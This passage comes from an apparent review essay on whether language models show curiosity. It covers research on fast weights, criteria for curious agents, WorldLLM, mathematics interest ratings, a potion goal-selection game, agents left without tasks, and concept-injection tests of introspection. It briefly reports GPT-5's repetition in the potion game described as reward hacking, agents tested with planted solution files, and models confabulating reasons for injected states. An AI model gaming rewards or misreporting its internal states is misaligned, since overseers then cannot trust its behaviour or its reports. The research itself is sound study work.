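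These products change stored text, but Karpathy had in mind something more like sleep. He told Patel that he builds up a context window during the day, and that in sleep the brain seems to distil some of it into its weights. He said language models had no such phase, and suggested giving each user a small set of weights that could change. *Do Language Models Need Sleep?* (Lee, McLeish and colleagues, 2026) describes an experimental model that does part of this. Before clearing its context, the model processes it several times and stores information from it in "fast weights", which can change during use. More passes improved results, especially on problems that needed deeper reasoning.

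The missing distillation phase therefore exists in a research model, and two widely used products review old sessions without being asked. Neither product's review quite amounts to return, because a schedule or standing process starts it and its purpose is to improve service. It would be more interesting if a system that could review anything kept going back to one unsolved problem that no user needed solved. Under OpenAI's evaluation, that behavior would earn no credit and might well count as a fault.

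### Five commitments for a curious agent

*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter standard for calling a system curious. It draws on the reinforcement-learning research that produced the formulas in the previous section, and Schmidhuber is a co-author. The paper lists five requirements, which it calls commitments, and suggests a behavioural test for each of the first four.

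| Commitment | What the agent must do | Suggested test |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the environment | Predict how the world will respond to its actions | Score each prediction against what happens |
| Update from interaction | Improve those predictions during the task because of what it observes | Compare its errors with those of an agent that didn't receive the observations |
| Act to learn | Choose actions because it expects them to improve its predictions | Offer actions of similar value to the task. It should prefer the more informative one, and stop preferring it when researchers remove the curiosity signal |
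| Retain the improvement | Keep what it has learned after the context is gone | Clear the context and keep the stored memory. Its accuracy should survive, but not if researchers wipe the memory too |
| Choose what to investigate | Set its own questions | None |

An agent that meets the first four commitments is curious about a subject someone has given it. The fifth applies to open-ended inquiry, where nobody has specified the subject. Three of the commitments correspond roughly to marks of food for thought. Updating corresponds to gain, while acting to learn and choosing what to investigate both correspond to selection. Retaining an improvement makes return more useful but doesn't produce it. None of the commitments requires cost, and satiation would follow only if the agent moved on when it expected little further improvement.

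Amayuelas and colleagues conclude that current agents "explore stochastically", meaning they try different things by drawing different samples from an unchanging model. They also criticise training rewards like Dai and colleagues' perplexity bonus because these measure how unusual a model's answers are, not what it has found out about the world. The agent Voyager saves and reuses programs that have worked, but it never scores a prediction, so it can't choose actions to improve its predictions. The automated research systems The AI Scientist and AlphaEvolve can pursue their own subgoals, but only within problems that people have set.

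They also consider the objection that learning within the context window may satisfy the first two commitments, since a model's predictions often improve as observations accumulate there. They answer that this alone doesn't make the agent choose actions for what it would learn from them, and that the improvement disappears with the context.

A coding agent that prints the value of a variable before changing any code has a practical reason to do so, since the information helps it fix a bug. Its behavior therefore doesn't show that the first part of that answer is too strong, even though the agent appears to be acting to learn. The suggested test removes this practical reason by making the actions equally useful for the task, so that only an agent that also values the information for its own sake should prefer the informative one.

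### WorldLLM, a partial success

Amayuelas and colleagues cite *WorldLLM* (Levy, Colas and colleagues, 2025) as an example of a system that meets the first four commitments. The system explores a text game in which water makes seeds grow into plants, a baby small herbivore needs one grown plant to grow, and a baby big herbivore needs two. The game gives no points.

WorldLLM has three parts. The Statistician is a small language model that predicts what will happen after an action, using a list of written hypotheses in its prompt. The Scientist, which uses the same language model, suggests changes to the hypotheses. Each list's score is the total log-probability that the Statistician gives to the events observed so far in that round, and the program accepts a new list with probability

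min(1, e^(new score − old score))

It therefore always accepts a better list, and accepts one that scores a point lower about 37 percent of the time. The Experimenter chooses the actions and earns a reward for finding events that the Statistician predicts badly. Once the hypotheses explain the events it has found, it has an incentive to look for others.

Levy and colleagues checked how often the right outcome was among the Statistician's three most probable ones. Without hypotheses, this never happened when something grew. After 400 rounds, it happened 74 percent of the time for plants and 29 percent for big herbivores, but only 2 percent for small herbivores. The hypotheses also lowered accuracy on picking up a single object from 100 to 67 percent.

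Rewarding the Experimenter for learning progress, measured event by event, worked much worse (3 percent for plants and zero for both kinds of animal). The measurements were noisy, and the Experimenter spent most of its time walking up to things. This result doesn't remove the objection to prediction error as a reward. The game's most complicated events took the longest sentences to describe, which made them hard to predict. Levy and colleagues don't expect complexity and difficulty of prediction to match so well in richer environments.

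The system's learning was fairly shallow. When the researchers changed the wording of the game's descriptions, accuracy on everything that grows went back to zero. The Scientist had often copied examples into its hypotheses instead of stating a general rule. It also judged hypotheses only by the latest events, so it could forget earlier lessons. Even so, WorldLLM shows that a system built around language models can look for what it doesn't understand without outside reward. A separate network with two layers of 64 units does the looking, not a language model. If WorldLLM has a counterpart to curiosity, it belongs to the whole system, much as Buckner would expect.

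WorldLLM doesn't meet the fifth commitment because its designers decided what its hypotheses could be about. Amayuelas and colleagues think another system, AutoDiscovery, comes closest. It compares a model's belief in a hypothesis before and after an experiment on real data and uses the size of the change to guide its choice of hypotheses. It doesn't need a research goal, though people still supply the data.

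### "Not demonstrated" and absent

Anyone with access to WorldLLM's code can see what rewards the Experimenter, but nobody can read a large model's weights in this way. Amayuelas and colleagues therefore limit their verdicts to *explicit* systems, whose relevant parts can be inspected. They call a system *implicit* if the relevant computation might be happening inside a network. Until someone tests such a system, they say, the right conclusion is that curiosity "has not been demonstrated".

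This is a weaker statement than Karpathy's claim that models "have no equivalent". Inspecting a design reveals only what the designers put there, so the absence of a curiosity module is very weak evidence that training has left no such interest in the weights. Anthropic's scheduled review appears to have no component for pursuing a question for its own sake, judging by its published description. Experiments would be needed to find out whether Claude itself has something of the kind.

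### Thinking about one's own thoughts

The first commitment conflicts with food for thought because it requires an agent to predict how the world responds to its actions, and it excludes any signal computed over the agent's own output. Someone puzzling over the mirror question in bed is working almost entirely on her own output. She also fails to meet the second commitment, because she observes nothing new. Galileo's thought experiment with the two stones wouldn't count as curiosity either.

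There are good reasons for the exclusion. A model can make its own output more varied, more confident or easier to predict without learning anything, as the failed training runs in the previous section showed. Even people can't always tell whether their thoughts are any good. William James had thoughts on nitrous oxide that seemed profound until the drug wore off. A system that sets its own problems and grades its own answers may never discover such mistakes, because it lacks the outside feedback that can correct a person.

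However, people also learn by thinking, as the example of factoring 391 showed, and Schmidhuber's measure, compression progress, includes this kind of learning. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* describes compression progress as occurring while new observations arrive, but the formula also applies when someone thinks without new observations. The first two commitments are stricter on this point than the tradition they come from.

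A defender of the commitments could count a notebook or a calculator as part of the environment. Multiplying 17 by 23 on a calculator is then an action, and the number on the display is the environment's response. This works for arithmetic and for proofs that a program can check, but it works badly for a notebook, which contains only what the thinker wrote in it.

It would be better to separate where an improvement comes from and how a researcher tests it. The improvement may come entirely from the thinker's own thoughts, as long as the test is about something the thinker can't make true by saying so, such as the next line of the cipher or what a mirror does to a clock. Galileo would meet this standard, but a reward for unusual or confident answers still would not. Under the second commitment, researchers would then compare a system that had time to think with one that had the same information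 but no time to think.

Even this version doesn't cover all food for thought. A person may spend years thinking about what she owes her parents or why a novel ends as it does, and these questions may have no hidden answer to test her on. Her answers could become more consistent, but that alone wouldn't show progress, since a system can also become more consistent by repeating itself. Researchers can leave such questions out of a first experiment, though people would probably name them among the best examples of food for thought.

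Lin and colleagues' study has nearly the right design for the questions that have answers. Their models thought about a background without receiving any new information, then answered a question they hadn't seen. They needed fewer tokens than models that hadn't thought about the background beforehand. This gain counts only under the amended version of the commitments. Even then, it would be evidence of just one of the five marks, because the researchers chose every background and told the models to think about it.

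## Testing what models find interesting and what they choose to pursue

The simplest way to find out what interests a language model is to ask it to rate ideas. Ratings are weak evidence, because the model can rate one idea highly without rating another lower. A choice among goals is better evidence, since a turn used on one goal can't be used on another. A model's behaviour when it has no task would be stronger evidence still, provided that nothing in its instructions suggests what to do. Researchers have tried all three methods, mostly on models released in 2025.

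### Rating mathematics problems

Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025), in *A Matter of Interest*, compared how people and models judge mathematics problems. They recruited 63 people with some college mathematics on the crowdsourcing site Prolific. Each person thought about ten problems for at least a minute each and rated how interesting and how difficult they were from 0 to 100. Most of the 18 problems came from American school competitions or were variants the researchers made by changing the numbers or the steps. One problem, "What is 28 + 13?", helped catch careless raters. Twelve models, including GPT-5, o3, DeepSeek R1 and three from Mistral, rated the same problems 20 times each.

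The researchers averaged the ratings of each problem and calculated R², the share of the variation in people's averages that a model's averages account for. R² ranged from 0.48 to 0.78. When the researchers repeatedly split the people into two random halves, the halves' averages agreed with each other at 0.72. The best models, Mistral's, therefore predicted people's average interest about as well as half of the people predicted the other half. Some of this agreement is easy to achieve, because it is easy to guess that 28 + 13 will bore people who like mathematics, and with only 18 problems, one or two obvious cases can raise R² a good deal.

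The models differed more from people in how they related interest to difficulty. Within one person's ratings, the R² between the two averaged 0.47. In the reasoning models it was 0.9 or higher, so their difficulty ratings almost fully predicted their interest ratings. Part of the gap may be noise, since each person rated a problem only once. Difficulty is an unreliable guide to interest, since multiplying two twenty-digit numbers by hand is hard but dull, while the mirror question is interesting and requires no mathematics. Rewarding prediction error has a similar fault, as the random numbers showed.

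A model can also match people's average rating without matching the spread of their ratings. Suppose half of the people rate a problem 20 and the other half rate it 80, while a model rates it 50 every time. The averages are equal, but each of the model's ratings would have to move 30 points to reproduce the people's. The Wasserstein distance measures the average movement needed. Two random halves of the people were 9.5 points apart. Mistral 7B, a small model, was 12.4 points from the people, GPT-5 was 21.2 and o3 was 21.9. The pooled ratings of four models, three of them from Mistral, were 9.1 points from the people's.

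The models' reasons also varied less than people's. Mishra and colleagues asked 48 contestants at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad how important features such as a simple and elegant statement are in making a problem interesting. For every feature, the answers ranged from "not important" to "very important". Most models, sampled 50 times, used only one or two of the four levels for each feature.

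These results about variety matter less here than they do to someone who wants to use a model in place of a crowd of people, because one person with settled tastes would also give much the same answer 50 times.

Four reasoning models wrote more before rating a school-competition problem interesting than before rating one dull. Interest may affect how long a model thinks, but difficulty could also explain the pattern. These models' ratings of interest almost coincide with their ratings of difficulty, and a hard problem takes more working through whether or not it is interesting. The pattern also disappeared on Olympiad problems. Mishra and colleagues suggest that these may take so long to understand that interest makes little difference.

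Even if a model's interest ratings matched people's perfectly, they would not show whether the model itself finds the problems interesting. Language models have learned from a great deal of text in which people praise competition problems or complain about them, so they could predict human interest without sharing it, just as a bookseller can tell which thriller a customer will enjoy without wanting to read it herself. A request to rate how interesting a problem is also doesn't specify whether the rating should describe the model's own interest or people's.

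The prediction seems to depend on familiar material. When models had written the problems, even the best model's ratings correlated with people's at only 0.34, which chance could explain. Borah, Jin and Mihalcea (2025), in *The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs*, found worse agreement outside mathematics. They told six models to take the perspective of each of 18 countries and rank 16 topics by how curious people there are about them. They compared the rankings with how many questions each country's users had posted about each topic on Yahoo! Answers. The correlation was 0.17 for a small Llama model, −0.22 for GPT-5 and −0.29 for GPT-4o. Question counts are a rough measure of curiosity, since people also post when they need advice about a rash or a tax form. But a model that rates mathematics problems much as people do may still be poor at predicting what else interests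 them.

### Asking questions and following up surprises

Models also ask questions of their own accord, which can look like a sign that they want to know something. In *What Makes a Question Curious?*, Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues (2026) examined questions that assistants asked users in four public collections of conversations. They used GPT-5 mini to sort the questions by what they invited the user to do. "What assumptions are you making?" counted as curiosity-oriented because it invites reflection. "What format should I use?" and "Would you like me to continue?" didn't, because they only keep the task or the conversation going. Between 17 and 28 percent of the questions were curiosity-oriented, depending on the collection. People who checked a sample of the labels agreed with GPT-5 mini 92 percent of the time on which questions were curiosity-oriented.

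One of the four collections consists of replies that people wrote in the role of an assistant, and the others include replies from models as old as GPT-4 and Vicuna. A larger problem is that the labels describe a question's effect on the user. A teacher may ask a class why ice floats when she already knows the answer. Borah and colleagues therefore use "model curiosity" for observable behaviour and make no claim about an inner state. To find out whether a model wanted the answer, researchers would have to look at what it did next, such as whether it used the answer or followed it up.

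Training may also discourage questions of this kind. The study also asked 50 people to compare a direct answer, a routine question and a curious question as replies to the same message. They usually preferred the direct answer, but more often chose the curious question as the one that would keep them thinking. Training a model on such preferences will probably make it ask fewer curious questions.

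Agents (models that act through software tools) can also show curiosity by looking into something they didn't expect to find. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, tested this by planting complete solutions where agents would come across them. On two sets of tasks, the solution was a file called "solution.sh" in the agent's working folder. On the third, a help page listed a command that "returns the complete solution to this task". They tested the open model gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7, and versions of Cohere's Command A Reasoning that they had trained further, with ten attempts at each task.

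| Tasks | Attempts in which the agent saw the solution | Attempts in which it opened or used it |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench (work at a computer's command line) | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld (email, calendars and other everyday apps) | Over 90% | At most 6% |

The agents could use the solutions. When the researchers put one directly into the user's message, the agents worked it into their plans and succeeded much more often. Another model read the reasoning from attempts in which an agent had seen a solution but not used it. It found no case in which the agent suspected a trap, and the reasoning typically didn't mention the solution.

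More reasoning helped on some tasks. At the lowest reasoning setting, gpt-oss-120b followed up 18 percent of the Terminal-Bench solutions it had seen, compared with 46 percent at the highest. On the software repairs, giving agents a special file-editing tool made them less likely to open a solution they had seen, perhaps because they started editing before looking around. Even on the original tasks, which had no planted solutions, success rose by about 2.6 points on average when agents were told to explore first. Engländer and colleagues also tried three ways of training agents to follow up what they noticed, but none worked.

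Only the failures to open the file provide much evidence about curiosity. Opening it would have helped with the assigned task, so an agent that always did so might have had purely practical reasons. An agent that passes over the answer to its own problem seems unlikely to stop for something merely interesting. That inference is fairly weak, because an agent with a task has a reason to ignore distractions, and a programmer absorbed in a bug overlooks things too. The study compared models with each other and did not measure how many people would have opened the file. Developers may also train models not to use leaked answers, and this habit might not appear in a model's written reasoning.

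### Choosing which potion to make

In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) gave models a game in which the player sets the goals. In an earlier experiment, 175 people played it as apprentice alchemists who could make six potions. Each potion requires two or four ingredients in a particular order. On each turn, the player chooses a potion, adds ingredients one at a time and learns whether the flask fills. There are 12 ordered ways to choose two ingredients out of four and 24 ways to order all four, so finding a recipe takes some trial and error. Some recipes share a hidden structure, so solving one can help with another.

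After 12 practice turns on assigned potions, the player has 144 turns to make whatever she likes. She then takes an unannounced test, in which she must make each of the six original potions four times without feedback, along with two new potions whose recipes she could infer from the others. People received no extra pay or course credit for learning the recipes. A player who finds one recipe and repeats it for 144 turns will have an almost perfect record, but she will know only one of the six original potions and so score 17 percent on that part of the test.

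The researchers measured how widely players spread their choices using entropy:

entropy = −Σ p × ln p

Here *p* is the share of the free turns a player spends on each potion. Entropy is 0 if she always makes the same potion and about 1.79 if she divides her turns equally among all six. The people's average of 1.67 corresponds to dividing turns equally among a little over five potions. An entropy of 0.12 corresponds to spending about 97% of turns on one potion and the rest on another.

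Each of the five models played 50 times. The table gives averages, with test scores for the six original potions.

| Player | Correct during free turns | Correct on the surprise test | Entropy of choices | Chose the same potion again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 64% | 1.67 | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 99% | 1.51 | 53% |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 22% | 0.12 | 93% |
| Qwen3 32B | 68% | 19% | 0.20 | 94% |
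| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% | 16% | 0.12 | 93% |
| Centaur | 26% | 17% | 1.41 | 35% |

In at least half of its games, GPT-5 was right on almost every free turn. Its median test score was 17 percent, which is what a player would get by knowing a single recipe. Qwen3 behaved similarly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also kept to one potion, the first on the list, but usually didn't find its recipe. When the researchers reworded the game to be about acrobatic moves instead of potions, Claude's success rate on the free turns rose from 7 to 45 percent. Centaur, a model trained to imitate participants in psychology experiments, changed potions more often than people did and learned very little.

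Gemini 2.5 Pro is the exception. It spread its turns almost as widely as people did and learned all six recipes in nearly every game, although nothing rewarded it for learning more than one. Exploring left it with fewer full flasks, because it could have filled the flask on almost every later turn by sticking with the first recipe it found. This is evidence for two of the five marks, selection and gain, and for a third, cost, if a full flask is worth anything to the model.

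A less flattering explanation is that a numbered list of six potions looks like a to-do list, and Gemini may work through lists because its training rewarded completing tasks. GPT-5's approach is also a sensible reading of the rules, which describe how to fill the flask but don't require the player to learn every recipe. Molinaro and colleagues describe the repetition as reward hacking, meaning that the model exploits a known solution to get positive feedback. But people weren't told to learn every recipe either, and most of them explored. The game shows what models do when the goal is unclear, and two leading models from the same year did nearly opposite things.

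The models also had an advantage on the test. Each prompt included a record of all the earlier turns, so Gemini could look up a recipe that a person would have had to remember.

The main result held up under several checks. GPT-5 had played with minimal reasoning, which could have explained its lack of variety. When it reasoned step by step before each choice, it kept to one potion even more strictly (an entropy of 0.04), though its test score rose to 32 percent. Gemini switched potions more often when it reasoned. The researchers also told the models to act as university students taking part for course credit. GPT-5's test score went from 22 to 23 percent, so its repetition doesn't seem to depend on the character it is playing.

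GPT-5.4, a newer model, played on a website like the one people had used. It scored 18 percent on the test and often repeated the same potion and ingredients even when they were wrong. Molinaro and colleagues point out that a model may do badly on a website because it has trouble seeing the screen, so this check isn't enough evidence by itself.

GPT-5's behaviour is evidence against satiation. Once it had found a recipe, it could learn nothing by making the same potion again, but it kept doing so for well over a hundred turns. People can also persist too long. In a second game, players filled fishing nets with one kind of animal and lost the contents if they switched to another. People stayed with their first choice after switching had become the better option, and Gemini and Qwen3 did so to a similar degree. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched in only 10 of its 40 games, and only once in each of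 those. But filling a net earned a point, so this game measures persistence in pursuing a reward more than it measures interest.

### Putting a price on a favourite topic

In the potion game, it is hard to judge how much a model gives up by exploring, because nobody knows what a full flask is worth to it. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) describes a design with an explicit price for exploring. The model can explore four rooms along a hallway, each containing 20 letters addressed to it. The letters in one room concern subjects that the model has already called interesting. The other rooms contain coding problems, repetitive chores, and criticism of the model. The session begins with a tour of all four rooms, so the model has some experience of each before it chooses.

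In one version, the model learns after four letters that entering a room costs coins. The room with the model's favourite subjects costs 20 coins, the coding and chore rooms cost 10 each, and the room with the criticism costs 2. In another version, the model earns coins for entering a room, with 2 coins for the favourite subjects and 20 for the criticism. A model that keeps going back to its favourite subjects pays ten times the price of the criticism room in the first version, and gives up most of what it could earn in the second.

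If the model can't use the coins for anything, paying 20 is as easy as paying 2, and it may save them only because its training text is full of games in which players do that. The test also relies on the model's own statements to identify its favourite subjects. If its choices matched those statements, that would show it is consistent, but a model playing a character who loves philosophy could be consistent in the same way. A better test would let coins buy extra time to think about a question, since the model would then have to give up thinking about one idea to think about another.

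### Leaving a model alone

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) gave no task to six models released between April and August 2025: Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5, o3, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model ran three times for ten cycles. At the end of a cycle, the software restarted the model with its earlier messages and a note the model had written to itself. The model could store memories and send messages to a human operator, who gave short replies but didn't start conversations.

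The 18 runs fell into three patterns. In seven, the model gave itself a project and worked on it. In four, it ran small experiments on itself, such as predicting, incorrectly, what it would do first in the next cycle. In the other seven, it wrote philosophy about its own nature. All the GPT-5 and o3 runs were projects, and all the Claude Opus 4.1 runs were philosophy. Grok 4 produced one run of each kind.

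One o3 run looks a lot like following an interest. Nobody had mentioned ants to the model, but it began with how they find food by laying scent trails, which programmers have imitated in methods for finding short routes. In the third to fifth cycles, it had the idea of a "negative" scent that would warn ants away from bad routes. It wrote out a method based on this idea, analysed a simple case mathematically and wrote a program to test it. It couldn't run the program, so it traced the steps in text and found four mistakes. However, nobody ran the program afterwards or checked whether the work had made the model better at solving related problems.

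The system prompt, the instructions that each model received at the start of every cycle, probably explains part of the models' behavior. It set no external task and let each model do what it wanted, but it also described the model as an agent "designed for continuous exploration", required it to choose what to explore, and ended with "Enjoy!" A model that follows instructions will explore after reading this, whether or not it has any inclination to. The prompt also suggested a subject by describing how the model existed in cycles, kept memories from one cycle to the next, and wrote private notes to itself. It contained little other material, and in 11 of the 18 runs the model explored its own nature.

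The operator's replies also influenced what the models explored. In one Gemini run, the model asked about its purpose, and the operator replied that the study was about "what emerges" when an agent is free to investigate. The model then chose emergence as its first topic. In a run with Claude Opus 4.1, the operator questioned a link the model had drawn to a theorem in logic, and the model changed direction. Later, the operator remarked that their exchange couldn't be an infinite game because the operator was mortal. The model spent the end of the run on how limited time gives things meaning.

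The two Claude models sent the operator about eight messages per run, while GPT-5 sent about two and o3 fewer than one. The models that wrote most often also tended to write about themselves. The operator may have encouraged this, or a model writing about itself may have more to ask a person, but six models are too few to tell which explanation is right.

Each model's consistency is also less impressive than it looks, because Szeider set the temperature, which controls how randomly the software draws each token, to 0.2 or lower. At such settings the software nearly always takes the most probable token, so three runs from the same prompt will tend to start out alike. Low temperature can't be the only factor, because Grok 4 had a temperature of zero and varied the most. With three runs per model, it's hard to say more. Szeider thinks the patterns probably reflect the models' training data,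 and he doesn't claim that they show self-awareness.

The arrangement also couldn't show whether the model would return to a topic by choice. The software restarted the model on schedule and gave it a note about what it had planned, so the model only had to follow the note to stay with the ants. A test of return would have to give the model something else to do in between and then leave it free to choose. Ten cycles may also be too few to test satiation, and the collapse that Kellogg reported could be mistaken for it, because a model could stop writing about ants either when it had learned what it could or when its output had deteriorated.

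### The marks that remain untested

The newest model in any of these tests, GPT-5.4, is no longer among the latest. The 2025 models differed so much from one another that their results are a poor guide to how a newer model would behave.

| Mark | Closest evidence | Still untested |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | In Molinaro and colleagues' game, Gemini 2.5 Pro tried all six potions while GPT-5 mostly kept to one. In Szeider's study, o3 took up ants without a request | Whether a model prefers the same ideas after a change of wording, order and character |
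| Cost | Gemini gave up easy successes in order to explore. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* offers a design with explicit prices | Whether a model gives up something it can use elsewhere in order to go on thinking about an idea |
| Return | None | Whether a model resumes an idea after doing something else, without a note or schedule to prompt it |
| Gain | Gemini scored 99 percent on the surprise test, with a record of its turns in front of it | Whether thinking about an idea that the model chose improves its answers to new questions |
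| Satiation | GPT-5 went on making a potion whose recipe it already knew, which counts against it | Whether a model leaves an idea when it stops learning, and leaves random material sooner than material with a pattern |

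## Testing whether a model's reports about its thinking can be trusted

Suppose a language model reads the mirror question and writes, "That gives me something to think about." People write this so often that the sentence alone is nearly useless as evidence of what the model is thinking. It would be stronger evidence if some state inside the model had caused it, and if the model would have written something else without that state. Researchers can test this by putting a known state into a model and then asking the model about it.

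### Four criteria for a report

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four criteria that a model's description of its internal state must meet to count as introspective.

*Accuracy* means that the description is true. The mirror sentence would be accurate only if the model were in a state that has some of the effects of food for thought, such as making the model take up the question again when it has the choice.

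*Grounding* means that a different state would have led to a different description. Lindsey points out that a model may correctly call itself a transformer-based language model only because training taught it the phrase. Similarly, a model that writes the mirror sentence after every good argument will sometimes be right, even though the sentence doesn't depend on its state.

*Internality* means that the model doesn't get the description from its own output. A model that has written three pages about mirrors can infer from them that the question interests it, but so can any other reader.

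*Metacognitive representation* means that the model registers that it is in the state, and doesn't just turn the state into words. Lindsey imagines stimulating neurons that make a model say "love" and asking the model what it is thinking about. It may begin with the usual "I am thinking about" and then write "love" because the stimulation has made that the most likely next word. A state that only makes appreciative phrases more likely could produce the mirror sentence in the same way. Lindsey has only indirect evidence on this criterion, and he doesn't claim that a model that meets all four criteria has subjective experience.

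### Concept injection

To test grounding, a researcher has to know what state the model is in. In concept injection, the researcher knows the state because they create it. Lindsey made a concept vector for bread by recording a model's activations just before it replied to "Tell me about bread" and subtracting its average activations for other words.

Next, he started a new conversation and told the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into it. He then asked whether it detected one and, if so, what it was about. From just before this question until the end of the reply, the software multiplied the vector by a chosen strength and added it to the activations at one layer.

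In the control trials, the model received the same text but the software added nothing. A second model graded the replies. To succeed, a reply had to be coherent, claim to detect a thought and name the right concept. It also had to make the claim before mentioning the concept, because a model that has already written "bread" could infer from its own words that a thought had been added.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 percent of trials at the best injection strength and layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the model. In 100 control trials, it never claimed to detect a thought. Weak injections often went unreported, and strong ones could take over the reply. In one failed trial, Lindsey injected "ocean", and the model denied detecting anything but added that the ocean remained calm.

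A correct report is therefore rare but informative. There were no false alarms in 100 trials, but the true rate could still be up to about 3 percent, so a report is at least six or seven times as likely with an injection as without one. For the invented example of a model that writes "I can't stop thinking about this", the ratio was only 1.06. The absence of a report is much less informative. If half of the trials contain an injection, not getting a report lowers the probability that a trial contains one from 50 percent to only about 44 percent.

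Lindsey also tested two less interesting explanations. One was that the vectors make the model say yes to anything, but they didn't produce more yeses to unrelated questions whose answer was no. The other was that the model claims to detect a thought so that it can talk about bread. When he let it discuss any concept it chose if it detected nothing, it still succeeded in 18 percent of 50 trials.

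However, when Lindsey left out the explanation at the start of the conversation and asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", just 2 of 50 replies suggested introspection. When people say that something has given them food for thought, they usually do so without such a prompt.

Lindsey also tested whether a model could tell what it had meant to say. He showed Opus 4.1 a sentence, inserted an unrelated word such as "bread" as its reply, and asked whether it had intended the word. The model usually called the word an accident. If he had added the bread vector while the model was processing the sentence, it was more likely to accept the word as its own, and it made up a reason for having thought of bread. Adding the vector after the reply did not have this effect, so the model's answer depended on its earlier activations. A model might likewise report correctly that the mirror question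 had been on its mind but give the wrong reason.

### Thinking about one thing while writing another

A person can think about the mirror question while peeling potatoes. To see whether models can do anything similar, Lindsey told them to think about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", while copying out a sentence. In other trials, he told them not to think about the word. He then measured how closely the activations on each token of the copied sentence matched the word's concept vector.

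In all the models, the match was closer when he told them to think about the word than when he told them not to. Even when he told them not to, the match was usually closer than for unrelated words, much as people who try not to think of a white bear tend to think of one. In Opus 4.1, the match disappeared by the final layer, so the model represented aquariums while writing about something else, and the word had almost no effect on the text. In older models, the match remained in the final layer, as if they were close to writing the word.

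The effect depended on more than the word's appearance in the prompt. "If you think about aquariums, you will be rewarded" worked about as well as a direct instruction, and replacing the reward with a punishment reduced the match. There was little or no difference between prompts such as "I often think about aquariums" and "I don't often think about aquariums". Lindsey suggests that the model may compute how "attention-worthy" a piece of text is and mark it accordingly. This is fairly close to Karpathy's "rewarding to attend over", except that the promised reward is only a word in the prompt.

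Some models can therefore keep an idea active without writing about it, an ability that a counterpart to food for thought could use. But the idea was a single word, and the model kept it active for one sentence because someone had told it to. The experiment also doesn't show that the model used the idea. Lindsey adds that this kind of control may not require introspection.

A later Anthropic study, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, bears on whether a model can use what it holds in this way. The study describes a set of internal representations, called the J-space, that a model is ready to put into words. According to Anthropic's summary, once "France" is active there, Claude can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers prevented Claude from using the J-space, it still conversed normally but lost what Anthropic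 calls its higher-order cognitive functions.

### Reports depend on how people ask

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, made the test stricter by removing the vector before asking the model about it. They added the vector to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model only while the model processed an earlier exchange with fixed wording, so it could detect the injection only through information stored from that exchange. This is closer to the situation of a person who says that something she heard earlier has given her food for thought.

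At first, the injection had almost no effect, raising the probability of "yes" from 0.2 percent to 0.3 percent. The researchers then added to the prompt a document that explained how a model could access its earlier states and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. With this document, the injection raised the probability from 0.8 percent to 39.9 percent. When they converted the activity of earlier layers into word probabilities, the probability of "yes" came close to 100 percent a few layers before the end and then dropped sharply.

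Other results complicate the idea that the document persuaded the model to admit what it had detected. When the researchers asked more vaguely whether some concept seemed "particularly salient", accuracy was 68 percent without a document and 84 percent with meaningless filler text of the same length, where guessing would give 50 percent. In a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, the document about introspection lowered accuracy from 75 to 38 percent. Injections also changed the Qwen model's answers to confusing factual questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 26 percentage points. Whether a model says it finds something interesting may thus depend on how the question is worded.

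Smaller models can also fail the test because an injection makes them more likely to say yes in general. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, asked a Llama model with 8 billion parameters whether it detected an injected thought, and also whether humans can breathe underwater. Injections made "yes" more likely for both kinds of question by almost exactly the same amount (a correlation of 0.999). So they instead injected a vector into one of five sentences and asked the model which one it was, since a general tendency to say yes wouldn't help it choose. At the best of the many layers and injection strengths they tried, the same model was right about 88 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing.

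### Detecting something without knowing what it is

The mirror sentence is about a particular idea, so a trustworthy report has to identify the idea correctly. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, argue that models detect an injection without identifying its content. They injected 821 concepts into two very large open models. The Qwen model reported an injection 54 percent of the time at its best layer, but it named the right concept at most 14 percent of the time at any layer. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 75 percent were "apple".

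The model's wrong guesses were mostly common, concrete and pleasant words, whatever the concept was. If the model had partly recognised the concepts, they should have been related to them, such as "cake" for "bread". The timing also suggests two separate processes. Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into the reply, while correct ones took between 15 and 43 words, depending on the layer. When the researchers stopped adding the vector at the end of the prompt, the model detected injections about as often as before, but for injections in later layers it mentioned the right concept much less often. The continuing injection seems to have pushed the model towards the word, as it would in any conversation.

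Lederman and Mahowald compare this to Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's argument that people often notice a change in themselves and then make up an explanation for it. A model could similarly be in an unusual state and attribute it to whichever idea came up last.

Their controls also show how easily an injection can produce false reports. At one setting, the Qwen model said 29 percent of the time that it felt as though it had hands. It reported injected thoughts more often than this, so false reports of this kind don't explain the whole effect at that setting. At many other layers, though, it was as likely to say that *another* model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself.

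### A representation of the state, or a sensitivity to irregularity

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, ask what the successful reports are about. Everything a model does uses its internal states. A model that calls a film review negative uses an internal representation of the review's tone, but we wouldn't call that introspection. They argue that introspection in a strong sense requires a *second-order* representation, a representation of another internal state. They note that a simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations became too large. Such a rule might detect injections reliably without representing any state as its own.

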